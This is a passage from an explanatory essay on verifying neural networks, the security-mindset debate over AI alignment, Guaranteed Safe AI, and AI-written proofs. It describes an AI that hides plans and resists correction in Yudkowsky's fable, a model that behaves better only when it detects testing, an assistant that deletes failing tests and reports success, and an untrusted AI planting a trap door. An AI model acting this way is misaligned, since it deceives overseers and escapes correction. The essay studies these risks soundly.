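Once the solver has fixed which units are on, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and it can solve those quickly. But a network with n units has 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would prove that P equals NP, which few specialists believe.

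Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases in practice. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only when repairs are not enough. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units, while Reluplex handled 45 networks with 300 units each, all prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close and on a collision course.

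Newer verifiers first calculate a range for each unit's total over all permitted inputs. If that range is 0.2 to 0.9, for example, the unit is always on and the solver never has to split on it. Graphics processors can then work through many of the remaining cases at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. Some of these had originally taken days, and others had never finished. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

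The networks had grown 10,000-fold in nine years, but the properties had become much narrower. The collision property covers a whole range of flight situations, while each VGG-16 property covers tiny changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. Most units stay either on or off across all of those changes, so the solver has few cases to consider. The competition also included transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but these had only two or three layers and labelled about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

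Like seL4's designers, researchers in this field make proofs easier by changing the system they verify. They train networks to keep the calculated ranges narrow, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one of the best such networks labels 57% of unaltered images correctly. For 35% of images, a verifier can prove that the label is right and stays right when every pixel value changes by up to 8 steps. That is lower than the 47% for adversarial training in 2018, but no future attack can reduce it. If the attacker is limited to 2 steps, the figures rise to 84% and 66%.

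The guarantee also depends on the verifier, which is part of the trusted base. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of it. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, just as CompCert uses a separate checker for register assignments. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results, so a proof may not hold for borderline cases.

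### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a guarantee that does not require looking inside the network. They build a new classifier around the network. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, labels them with the network, and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

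Suppose the most common label comes up with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then no change to the image smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the new classifier's answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a normal distribution has a fraction p of its values. For p = 0.9 this is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

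The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and an attacker who alters the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d. Cohen and colleagues proved that, if the network labels 90% of the original cloud "cat", the attacker does best when the "cat" region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with every point beyond it labelled "dog". Because 90% of the cloud is on the "cat" side, this boundary must be 1.28σ, or 0.64, from the centre. Moving the cloud by 0.5 leaves about 61% of it on the "cat" side, so the answer stays the same. The vote is tied only when the cloud has moved by 0.64. Since this is the worst case, the guarantee holds for any network, however large or badly understood.

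Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, this method cannot certify a radius of more than about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The table gives their 2019 results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

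| Noise σ | Correct on unaltered photographs | Certified correct within a radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% within 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% within 1.0, 19% within 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% within 3.0 |

InceptionV3, an ordinary network that Athalye and colleagues used, labelled 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Without any attack, smoothed networks scored about 11 percentage points lower than that at the lowest noise level and 21 points lower at the middle one.

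The certified changes are also small. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could alter 1,000 pixel values by about 5 steps each, or all 150,528 by less than half a step each. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and concludes that no defence yet combines guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale.

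### Short proofs from an understanding of the network

Smoothing and most exact verification of image classifiers give a guarantee around one input at a time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted a guarantee about a network's accuracy over all its inputs. They first worked out how the network computes its answers (mechanistic interpretability), then used this understanding to shorten the proof.

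"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" covers 151 very small, single-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest proof is to run a network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, and each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

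The researchers found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the numbers they attend to. Because attention averages its inputs, many lists do not need a separate check. To cover the list 12, 50, 7, 31, it is enough to check lists such as 12, 50, 12, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31, which keep the largest number and the last one and contain at most one other. If the network gets all of those right, it also gets the original right. A proof that uses this takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every list separately, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. Even shorter proofs, which replace parts of the network with simplified versions, take 2²¹ operations but guarantee only about 70%.

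Each simplification leaves a small error with no pattern that anyone can describe, so a proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. If an error of 0.1% could double at every layer, it would exceed 100% after ten layers. In practice the errors seem mostly to cancel out, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. One of their proof strategies guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003% for networks that were almost always right. Those networks had one layer, whereas large language models have dozens.

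Later researchers extended the method but did not overcome this problem. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, and obtained useful bounds for most of these networks. The proofs also distinguished between two rival explanations of how such networks work. For one network, the first explanation led to a guaranteed accuracy of 100% and the second to 0%. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommended compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

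Researchers still had to write a proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) set out a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a second network trained to break the first one's internal activity into separate features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the recipe gave meaningful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took on the narrower task of extending what researchers observe about a transformer's attention on one input to all slightly altered versions of that input. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and related attempts to certify parts of a network still worked only on small models as of August 2026.

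The Alignment Research Center, which had funded Gross's project, has turned to estimates that come without a proof for the particular network. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a statistical summary of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. On random, untrained networks, it beat sampling that used the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer. It could therefore help with failures that are too rare for tests to find. But it gives only average-case assurance, and it needs a mathematical description of the inputs and of what counts as a failure, which is available for board games but not for conversations with the public.

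### Properties that nobody can write down

Larger computers and better solvers may reduce the cost of all these methods, but they will not supply the property to be proved. For a smoothed classifier g, the property is short:

g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ smaller than R.

Even this has a specification gap. A classifier that consistently labels a cat as a dog satisfies the specification, and rotating a photograph by a few degrees usually moves it far outside the radius, although any person would give it the same label.

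There is no agreed formula for "the answer is honest". Requiring every statement to be true would take a formal account of truth for any sentence a system might produce. It would also forbid honest mistakes and allow true statements that mislead. For example, a programming assistant might delete the tests that fail and report that all remaining tests pass, which is true but which most users would call dishonest. Requiring the system's statements to match its beliefs would take a definition of belief in terms of a network's weights and internal values, and researchers have not agreed on one. The theorem that Gross and colleagues use applies to any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, but honesty has no agreed specification.

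When researchers can't express the property they care about as a formula, they have to prove a substitute. One benchmark in the 2026 competition was inspired by European legislation requiring chatbots to disclose, when asked, that they are not human. Its designers took questions such as "are you a robot?", generated reworded versions, converted each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing each group. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier recognises every point in a box as that kind of question. This task and a similar one about medical questions produced 1,080 problems. The two best tools solved them all, proving the property for 418 boxes and finding counterexamples in the other 662.

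Neither number has a clear meaning for a user. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence, and a new wording of the question may fall outside every box. Even if the classifier always recognised the question, the chatbot could still claim to be human.

Engineers could define a dangerous approach for the collision-avoidance networks because the inputs were quantities such as speed and course. There is no such formula for honesty. One may eventually be found, since people used ciphers for thousands of years before Goldwasser and Micali found a satisfactory definition of secrecy for public-key encryption in 1982. But their definition only had to describe what an attacker can work out from a ciphertext. A definition of honesty would have to cover what words mean and what a listener will conclude from them. Proposals to prove whole AI systems safe would need similar definitions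 of harm and human intentions.

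## The security precedent in the debate on AI alignment, 2016 to 2026

People who want to prove AI systems safe often cite the history of computer security, as do some who doubt that such proofs will arrive in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made the most influential use of this history. MIRI is a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment since about 2003.

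### Yudkowsky's security-mindset argument

Yudkowsky took the phrase "security mindset" from Schneier. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalled opening a toy ant farm that contained a card for ordering live ants. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address a customer wrote on the card.

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky started from the familiar point that an attacker can find a flaw that random inputs would almost never trigger. He added that the danger comes from the search rather than from malice, so any process that selects strongly for particular results can push a program into states its developers never considered.

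He had applied this to AI in a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, with a fable about a system that developers build to produce smiles. At first it can only do this by making people happy. When the developers make it more capable, it considers injecting people with heroin, so they add a penalty for giving people drugs. After the next improvement, it looks for a way to make brains produce their own opiates, which the penalty does not cover. By then it can also predict that the developers would change its objective if they knew its plan, so it behaves in ways that reassure them.

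The argument behind the fable has five premises:

1. A capable AI system searches a wide range of actions for those that best achieve its objective.
2. Developers are unlikely to give it exactly the objective they want, so some harmful actions will score well.
3. A more capable system considers actions that its developers cannot foresee, so its good behaviour when it was weaker is poor evidence of what it will do.
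4. If developers forbid each harmful action as they discover it, the search moves to the nearest one they have not forbidden.
5. A sufficiently capable system could stop its developers from correcting it, so they may not survive the first serious failure.

Yudkowsky concluded that developers should build systems that never search for harmful actions, and should have strong reasons to believe they have succeeded before the systems become very capable.

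Yudkowsky used password files to illustrate what counts as a strong reason. A cautious programmer might encrypt the file and hide the key, but the computer can still recover the passwords, and an attacker may trick it into doing so. A better design stores only a hash of each password, which lets the computer check a password without being able to recover it. The secrecy of the passwords then no longer depends on keeping attackers from reading the file. Similarly, when someone told Yudkowsky that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast overnight, he replied that its safety should not depend on that guess. The system could suspend itself after a set amount of improvement, however quickly it came, and wait for a programmer's approval.

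The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Yudkowsky himself said that an AI system is not an adversary if everything goes right, and nothing would lead a system to look for gaps in its rules if it does not search for ways to achieve an objective.

### Lessons from twenty years of software security

*Security Mindset*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, drew on its author's experience of attacking and defending computer systems for a living since 2000. One organisation hired the author every year to test its website, and every year the site had the same flaw, which let an attacker type code into a form and have other people's browsers run it. The developers kept writing more complicated filters to recognise the latest attack in the author's report. They could have solved the problem by displaying whatever users typed as plain text, which no browser would run.

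The post still recommended listing attacks, because the software industry had needed many examples of this flaw before people understood the correct fix. It warned that alignment researchers may have to imagine their examples, since the first real one could kill everybody.

The author eventually found ways to make it impossible for developers to introduce about 80% of web vulnerabilities. Most of these methods took dangerous functions away from developers, as Rust does with unchecked pointers. AI researchers seemed unlikely to accept similar restrictions.

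Much of the post is about incentives. The best predictor of an organisation's security defects was how strongly its leaders supported security work. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security report without fixing the flaw. But the share price of the retailer TJX soon recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history, so most leaders had little reason to go that far.

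The post also wrongly called formal proofs of software "provably impossible" because of the halting problem. No single method can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, but proofs about particular programs are still possible. The seL4 team, for example, proved that every call to their kernel finishes. In the discussion that followed, the author agreed that the security properties people want could be proved for much software.

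The rest is one person's experience, but it is consistent with Anderson's account of why the market did not pay for security. It also applies fairly easily to AI companies, because they have deadlines and competitors like other software companies. The post contains much less evidence about how AI systems themselves behave.

### Whether a trained model is like an attacker

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argued that intuitions from security are a poor guide to alignment because most fields are not like security and machine learning has strange properties of its own. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer and lose little performance. They can also train copies of a model on different tasks, add up the changes to the weights, and get a model that is good at several of the tasks. Cryptographic protocols do not tolerate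 such changes. For example, a salt, the random data that a website should add to each password before hashing it, is nearly useless if added afterwards.

Pope's main point was that training has no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training technique produces a system with acceptable values 99% of the time, its success rate stays at 99%, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, does not change to defeat the technique. Pope considered that very close to a full solution.

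Pope accepted that users attack AI systems and that a clever prompt could get ChatGPT to break its rules. But he argued that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts, and that people are not perfectly robust either, because torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly. He thought perfect robustness mattered less than whether a system tries to avoid situations where it would fail, and that developers could train this preference far more easily.

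Critics replied that a neutral training procedure may still produce a system that is not neutral. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. They therefore disagreed about how often training produces a misaligned AI. His critics thought that most training objectives would miss a narrow target, while Pope thought that large models already generalised well from limited instructions.

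Others questioned the analogy for different reasons. One objection was that people notice security failures and overlook the many systems that nobody breaks. Another was that Yudkowsky's supporters had the argument backwards. On this view, caution is needed because people cannot write down what they want from a very powerful system, and the security mindset follows from this problem rather than being evidence for it.

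Pope is right that a fixed training procedure does not adapt as an attacker does. His examples of robustness are weaker evidence, because they mostly involve changes that nobody designed to do harm. A network can keep working after two of its layers are swapped and still fail when an attacker makes tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image.

The value of a 99% success rate also depends on what happens in the other 1% of cases. If each training run independently had a 1% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance of at least one such system would reach 50% after 69 runs. That risk would be acceptable if developers could detect and retrain the misaligned systems, but not if one of them could do irreversible damage.

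### MIRI's mathematical research

MIRI began a mathematical research programme in 2013 to find designs that developers would have good reason to trust. Its researchers often asked how they would solve a problem if they had unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky justified this approach with the history of chess. In the nineteenth century, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Shannon described a method that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and in 1997 a computer beat the world champion. Yudkowsky thought alignment was still at the stage chess had reached in Poe's time, because nobody could write a safe program even for an infinitely fast computer.

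One problem was how an AI system could safely rewrite itself. Suppose it installs a new version only after proving that version safe. In noughts and crosses, it can do this by checking every move the new version might make, but then the new version can't be cleverer than the old one. A more useful rule would be to trust any new version that proves each of its actions safe before taking it. To follow this rule, the system has to believe that everything the new version proves is true.

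Löb's theorem, from 1955, makes it difficult for an AI system to trust the reasoning of a successor. If a formal system T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P. If T could prove that implication for every statement P, including 0 = 1, it would prove that 0 = 1. An AI system that reasons in T therefore can't prove that everything its successor proves in T is true. It could trust a successor that uses weaker mathematics, but that successor could only trust one that uses weaker mathematics still. MIRI's researchers found partial solutions that used probabilities instead of certainties. seL4 and CompCert never had this problem, because people decided to trust the proof checker and the programs did not have to justify it.

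In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a second programme, much of it unpublished, to find ways to build advanced AI without relying on gradient descent. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the programme had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but he said the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought smarter-than-human AI might arrive.

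The earlier mathematical work continued on a small scale, and its team left in mid-2024, according to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee, speaking personally, considered that work a clear success because its ideas had spread widely, but thought the later research push had produced essentially nothing.

In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said its priority was now to persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and politicians had been more receptive than it expected. It still planned to continue some alignment research. A reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and that physics had also seemed stuck just before special relativity.

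The objection has some force. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 (MIRI 2024). Adjusted for inflation, it spent less over those five years than it cost to develop LOCK, a single secure operating system. A small group's failure to find new foundations for AI in a few years is weak evidence about what a larger effort could do.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and what it would prove

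Other researchers proposed to prove properties of AI systems without first finding a new theory of intelligence. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that powerful AI should run only on software and hardware proven to meet human requirements. AI systems would find the proofs, and people would rely on a simple program to check them. No system, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false statement. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that researchers could extract what neural networks had learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

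In May 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general framework with three components in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

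Suppose a neural network controls the cooling of a chemical reactor. The reactor starts at its normal temperature and suffers damage at 30 degrees above that.

1. The world model says that when the cooling is strong enough, the temperature rises by one degree in any minute with probability at most 1/3. Otherwise it falls by one degree, or stays where it is if it is already normal.
2. The specification says that the chance of damage within a year must be below 1 in 1,000.
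3. The verifier has to prove that the network always chooses strong enough cooling, and that this keeps the chance of damage below the limit.

The verifier can prove that the network always cools enough by exact methods like those for the collision-avoidance networks. For the chance of damage, give each temperature x a score of 2ˣ, where x is the number of degrees above normal. At any temperature between 1 and 29, the expected score a minute later is at most

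⅓ × 2ˣ⁺¹ + ⅔ × 2ˣ⁻¹ = 2ˣ,

so the score does not rise on average. At normal temperature the score is 1, and a minute later its expected value is at most ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 1 = 4/3. The expected score therefore grows by at most 1/3 a minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected score at the end is at most 1 + 175,200 = 175,201. If the temperature reaches 30, stop the calculation there with a score of 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The chance of this can be at most 175,201 divided by 2³⁰, which is about 1 in 6,100, and the specification holds.

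Once someone proposes the score, anyone can check it in a few lines. For a real system, finding a suitable score may be very hard, but AI could do that part. Engineers could also put a small program between the network and the pumps to override any setting that is too weak. They would then need to verify only that program, however complicated the network was.

### Objections to proving AI systems safe

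The proof above depends on the figure of 1/3. If the cooling pipes were partly blocked and the true probability of a rise was 0.4, the proof would still be valid for the model, but the actual chance of damage within a year would be about one in six.

Andrew Dickson made this objection in general form in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, while people care about what happens in the physical world. For the most serious threats, such as an AI system that helps somebody design a virus, a world model would have to predict how new biological material affects the human body, which nobody can do with nearly enough precision. Dickson also pointed out that an outsider given a proof about a physical machine still has to inspect the machine to confirm that it matches the proof.

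Engineers can partly answer him in the reactor case by monitoring the model's assumptions. They should expect about 480 rises a day if the probability is 1/3, and about 576 if it is 0.4. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large, so they would probably discover the blockage within a day. This works because temperature is easy to measure and the model is simple, whereas no such instrument exists to detect whether a chatbot is gradually misleading its users.

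Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI safety, defended a narrower position in 2025. He wanted to verify the software around AI systems rather than prove the systems themselves correct. He regarded the compact proofs by Gross and colleagues as roughly a negative result, because such proofs would require far too many resources for a realistic transformer. He also did not propose to write a specification of human values, because he expected a strong optimiser to exploit it. Under his approach, a system might be allowed to affect the world only by submitting programs with proofs that they meet a specification written by its overseers. Such a barrier could still leak through timing or hardware, so Dougherty treated proof as one layer of defence among several.

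In 2026 supporters of verification added the argument that a proof can protect against attackers and hostile authors. An online service that adds positive numbers, for example, might come with a proof that its output is always positive. If a hidden flaw let an attacker run any program on the service, the attacker could make it output zero. The proof therefore rules out every such flaw, even though its specification doesn't mention attacks. The same reasoning applies if the author of the code planted the flaw on purpose. Checking a proof does not depend on who wrote the program, so people could use code from an AI system they do not trust.

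This protection covers only what the specification forbids. Suppose an untrusted AI writes the copying function and adds a trap door, like the one in Multics, that writes outside the buffer when a message starts with a secret password. Clause 1 of the specification forbids this, so no proof could pass the checker. But the AI could also leave part of the previous user's message in the unused end of the buffer. No clause forbids that, so the checker would accept the code. The specification therefore needs more careful scrutiny when the code's author may be hostile than when the author is honest.

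### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, who led it at first, started work with the funded teams in 2024. ARIA described the original plan as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems. The programme was meant to help persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

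ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reported the programme's first big change. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for writing the models and proofs, but Dalrymple expected to reject every applicant because ordinary commercial models were likely to gain the same abilities soon. ARIA cancelled the competition and moved its £18 million to the tools that those models would use.

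ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems such as supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use equally powerful systems without one.

Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director, accepted in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She set a new aim of making society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software and hardware. Dalrymple had suggested starting with a verified firewall to protect the connections that power grids and water systems now make over the Internet. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components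 and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Safeguarded AI has therefore moved close to Dougherty's position. It now mainly aims to prove properties of the software that AI systems write, a task much like verifying seL4, and relies on others to align the systems themselves. One of the open questions Ammann lists for the programme is how well alignment methods will hold up as AI advances.

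### Retraining as a form of patching

AI companies mostly align their systems with a version of penetrate-and-patch. Testers known as red teams look for prompts and situations that make a model behave badly. Developers then train the model further, rewarding better behaviour in those cases, and the testers try again.

A software patch normally fixes one flaw, whereas retraining a model to correct a few hundred bad answers may also improve its behaviour in thousands of similar cases that nobody tried, as Pope would expect. But a programmer can read a patch and see why it works, while nobody can read the huge number of weights that retraining changes in the same way. The developers therefore have to judge the repair by testing the model again.

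This is difficult if a model can tell when it is being tested. In a hypothetical case, a model attacks somebody else's software project during a test. Its developers retrain it, and testers replay the scenario. The new version attacks less often but says more often that it is being tested.

The attack rate alone doesn't show whether a new model behaves better or only recognises more tests. Suppose the old model attacks in 40% of replays and the new one in 10%. If the new model never recognises a test, its behaviour has improved a great deal. But if it recognises the test in 75% of replays and never attacks in those, it must attack in 40% of the rest, so it would be as dangerous as the old model whenever it believed the situation was real.

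Counting only the replays in which the model does not mention a test would help but would not be enough, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it. A model may also mention that it is being tested but refrain from attacking for other reasons. The lower attack rate is therefore some evidence of improvement, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

Software testers rarely have to worry that a program will behave differently during tests, because a copying function, for example, handles a tester's message like anyone else's. A well-known exception is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software deliberately, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, if developers repeatedly reward good behaviour in situations that look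 like tests. This would be a real-world version of the last step in Yudkowsky's fable, where the system learns to look reassuring.

### Whether failures will remain repairable

Patching also works only if the victims survive until the repair. Yudkowsky compared advanced AI to a space probe, which can receive software updates from Earth unless a fault disables its radio. An AI system with the wrong objective would have a reason to prevent updates, because a corrected system would no longer pursue that objective. The 2022 post likewise predicted no recovery from the first real failure of a superhuman system. MIRI considers an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspend the most advanced research.

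The opposing view is that developers will see many smaller failures first and learn from them. Software companies have sometimes learned this way, as Microsoft did after the worms of 2001. Pope's argument also gives reason for optimism, because developers who find a training technique that works can keep using it without an attacker adapting to it.

Part of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will become more capable. If progress is gradual, developers have more chances to notice and repair problems. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a sudden jump in capability was the most controversial part of his case, but said most of the disasters he described did not depend on it.

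The number of failures that people need to learn from matters too. Suppose developers have to see 20 failures before they find a general solution, and each has a 1% chance of being irreversible. The probability that none of the 20 is irreversible is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the risk is 10% each time, the probability falls to 12%. Software developers often needed many failures. They patched RSA padding for 19 years without finding a lasting repair. This was tolerable because each attack exposed some secrets but left everyone able to try again.

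This calculation assumes that early failures teach developers how to prevent later ones, which is where the two sides disagree most. Yudkowsky compared testing a weak system and then running a stronger one to drawing balls from two different barrels, where any number of draws from the first teaches people nothing reliable about the second. Pope thought that good behaviour would usually carry over to stronger systems, as other abilities do. Researchers could test this by checking whether repairs to one model still work in much more capable ones, but only if the newer models do not behave better simply because they recognise that they are being tested.

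Anyone who expects an irreversible failure needs a robust method before it happens, but such methods have been slow to develop. Peters called for certified security code in 1967, and the seL4 team finished its proof 42 years later. When MIRI polled its researchers in late 2023, their median estimate was that AI with general human-level abilities would arrive in nine years. MIRI has responded by asking governments for more time, while ARIA is trying to produce proofs faster by having AI systems write them.

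## AI systems that write proofs and find flaws, 2025 and 2026

For half a century, proving software correct depended mainly on the time of the few specialists who could write the proofs. In 2025 and 2026, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, took over much of that work. These models often produce text that looks right but is wrong. That is a serious problem in ordinary programming, but it is tolerable in machine-checked proofs because the checker rejects invalid ones.

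### Why an unreliable author can write proofs

A proof assistant rejects any proof with a faulty step, so a model can make many attempts without anyone having to read the failures. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of proving a lemma on each attempt. After 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misreads a lemma tends to misread it again, but the proof assistant's error messages also help it improve its next attempt.

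If the same model writes a program, tests catch only some of its mistakes. They could easily miss a copying function that goes wrong only at 512 characters.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) called writing proofs one of the best applications of language models. He argued that for most systems, bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. He expected AI to make proofs much cheaper and to increase demand for them, since he would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than ask people to review it. In December 2025 a specialist still had to guide the work, but Kleppmann thought it could become fully automatic within a few years.

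The argument depends on the proof checker rejecting false proofs. Kleppmann considered it virtually impossible to get a false proof past a checker, because checkers are small and people can verify them too. But a model that makes millions of attempts is more likely than a person to stumble on a bug in the checker, so it is worth running important proofs through a second, independently written checker.

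### From single steps to whole proofs

In 2025 the verification company Galois tried out Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project.

The seL4 proof contains thousands of lemmas about a real system, so it became a test of how far models could get without that help. In February 2026, AutoReal, a prover based on a small language model, proved 52% of 660 theorems from the project, compared with 27% in earlier attempts. Another group combined a model with a step-by-step search and Isabelle's automatic tools, and proved up to 78% of a different selection of theorems.

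These rates probably overstate how much of a new proof the models could write. The seL4 team had already worked out which lemmas and invariants the proof needed, and the invariants had taken most of the effort in the first refinement. The proofs had also been public for years, so some may have been in the models' training data.

A project by Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore is better evidence about new work. He used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that handle digital assets. The checker enforces rules much like Rust's. According to a June 2026 presentation from Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof assistant, Claude repaired broken proofs, applied existing patterns to new cases and handled routine cases. New proof strategies still required a person, and the part about function calls took two days. The project's 39,000 lines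 took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. If that estimate is right, the work went roughly four or five times faster.

By December 2026, models needed much less guidance. Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The proof took 11 days and contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The researcher in charge gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. Anthropic says the first attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded after the researchers gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

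The statement of Fermat's theorem conveniently fits on one line, and few statements about software are that short. A program confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement that appears in Lean's standard library.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Most open-source libraries have no formal specification, so Anthropic's security researchers and Theorem, a verification start-up, instead used tests that the libraries' developers had already written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries. The team included Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross, who had earlier written compact proofs about small neural networks.

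A developer who submits a library to OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, also writes a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's random bytes to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the new method uses it:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that make the program crash if it touches memory it should not, or does anything else whose effect C leaves undefined.
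2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem. The theorem states that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, however the operating system responds and wherever it places the program in memory.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The software generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude proves that one.

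A fuzzer running the same harness might try billions of inputs. The theorem covers every input below 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The model can easily cheat in the fourth step, because a library that does nothing never crashes. So the team penalised changes to the library, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and logged and audited every change.

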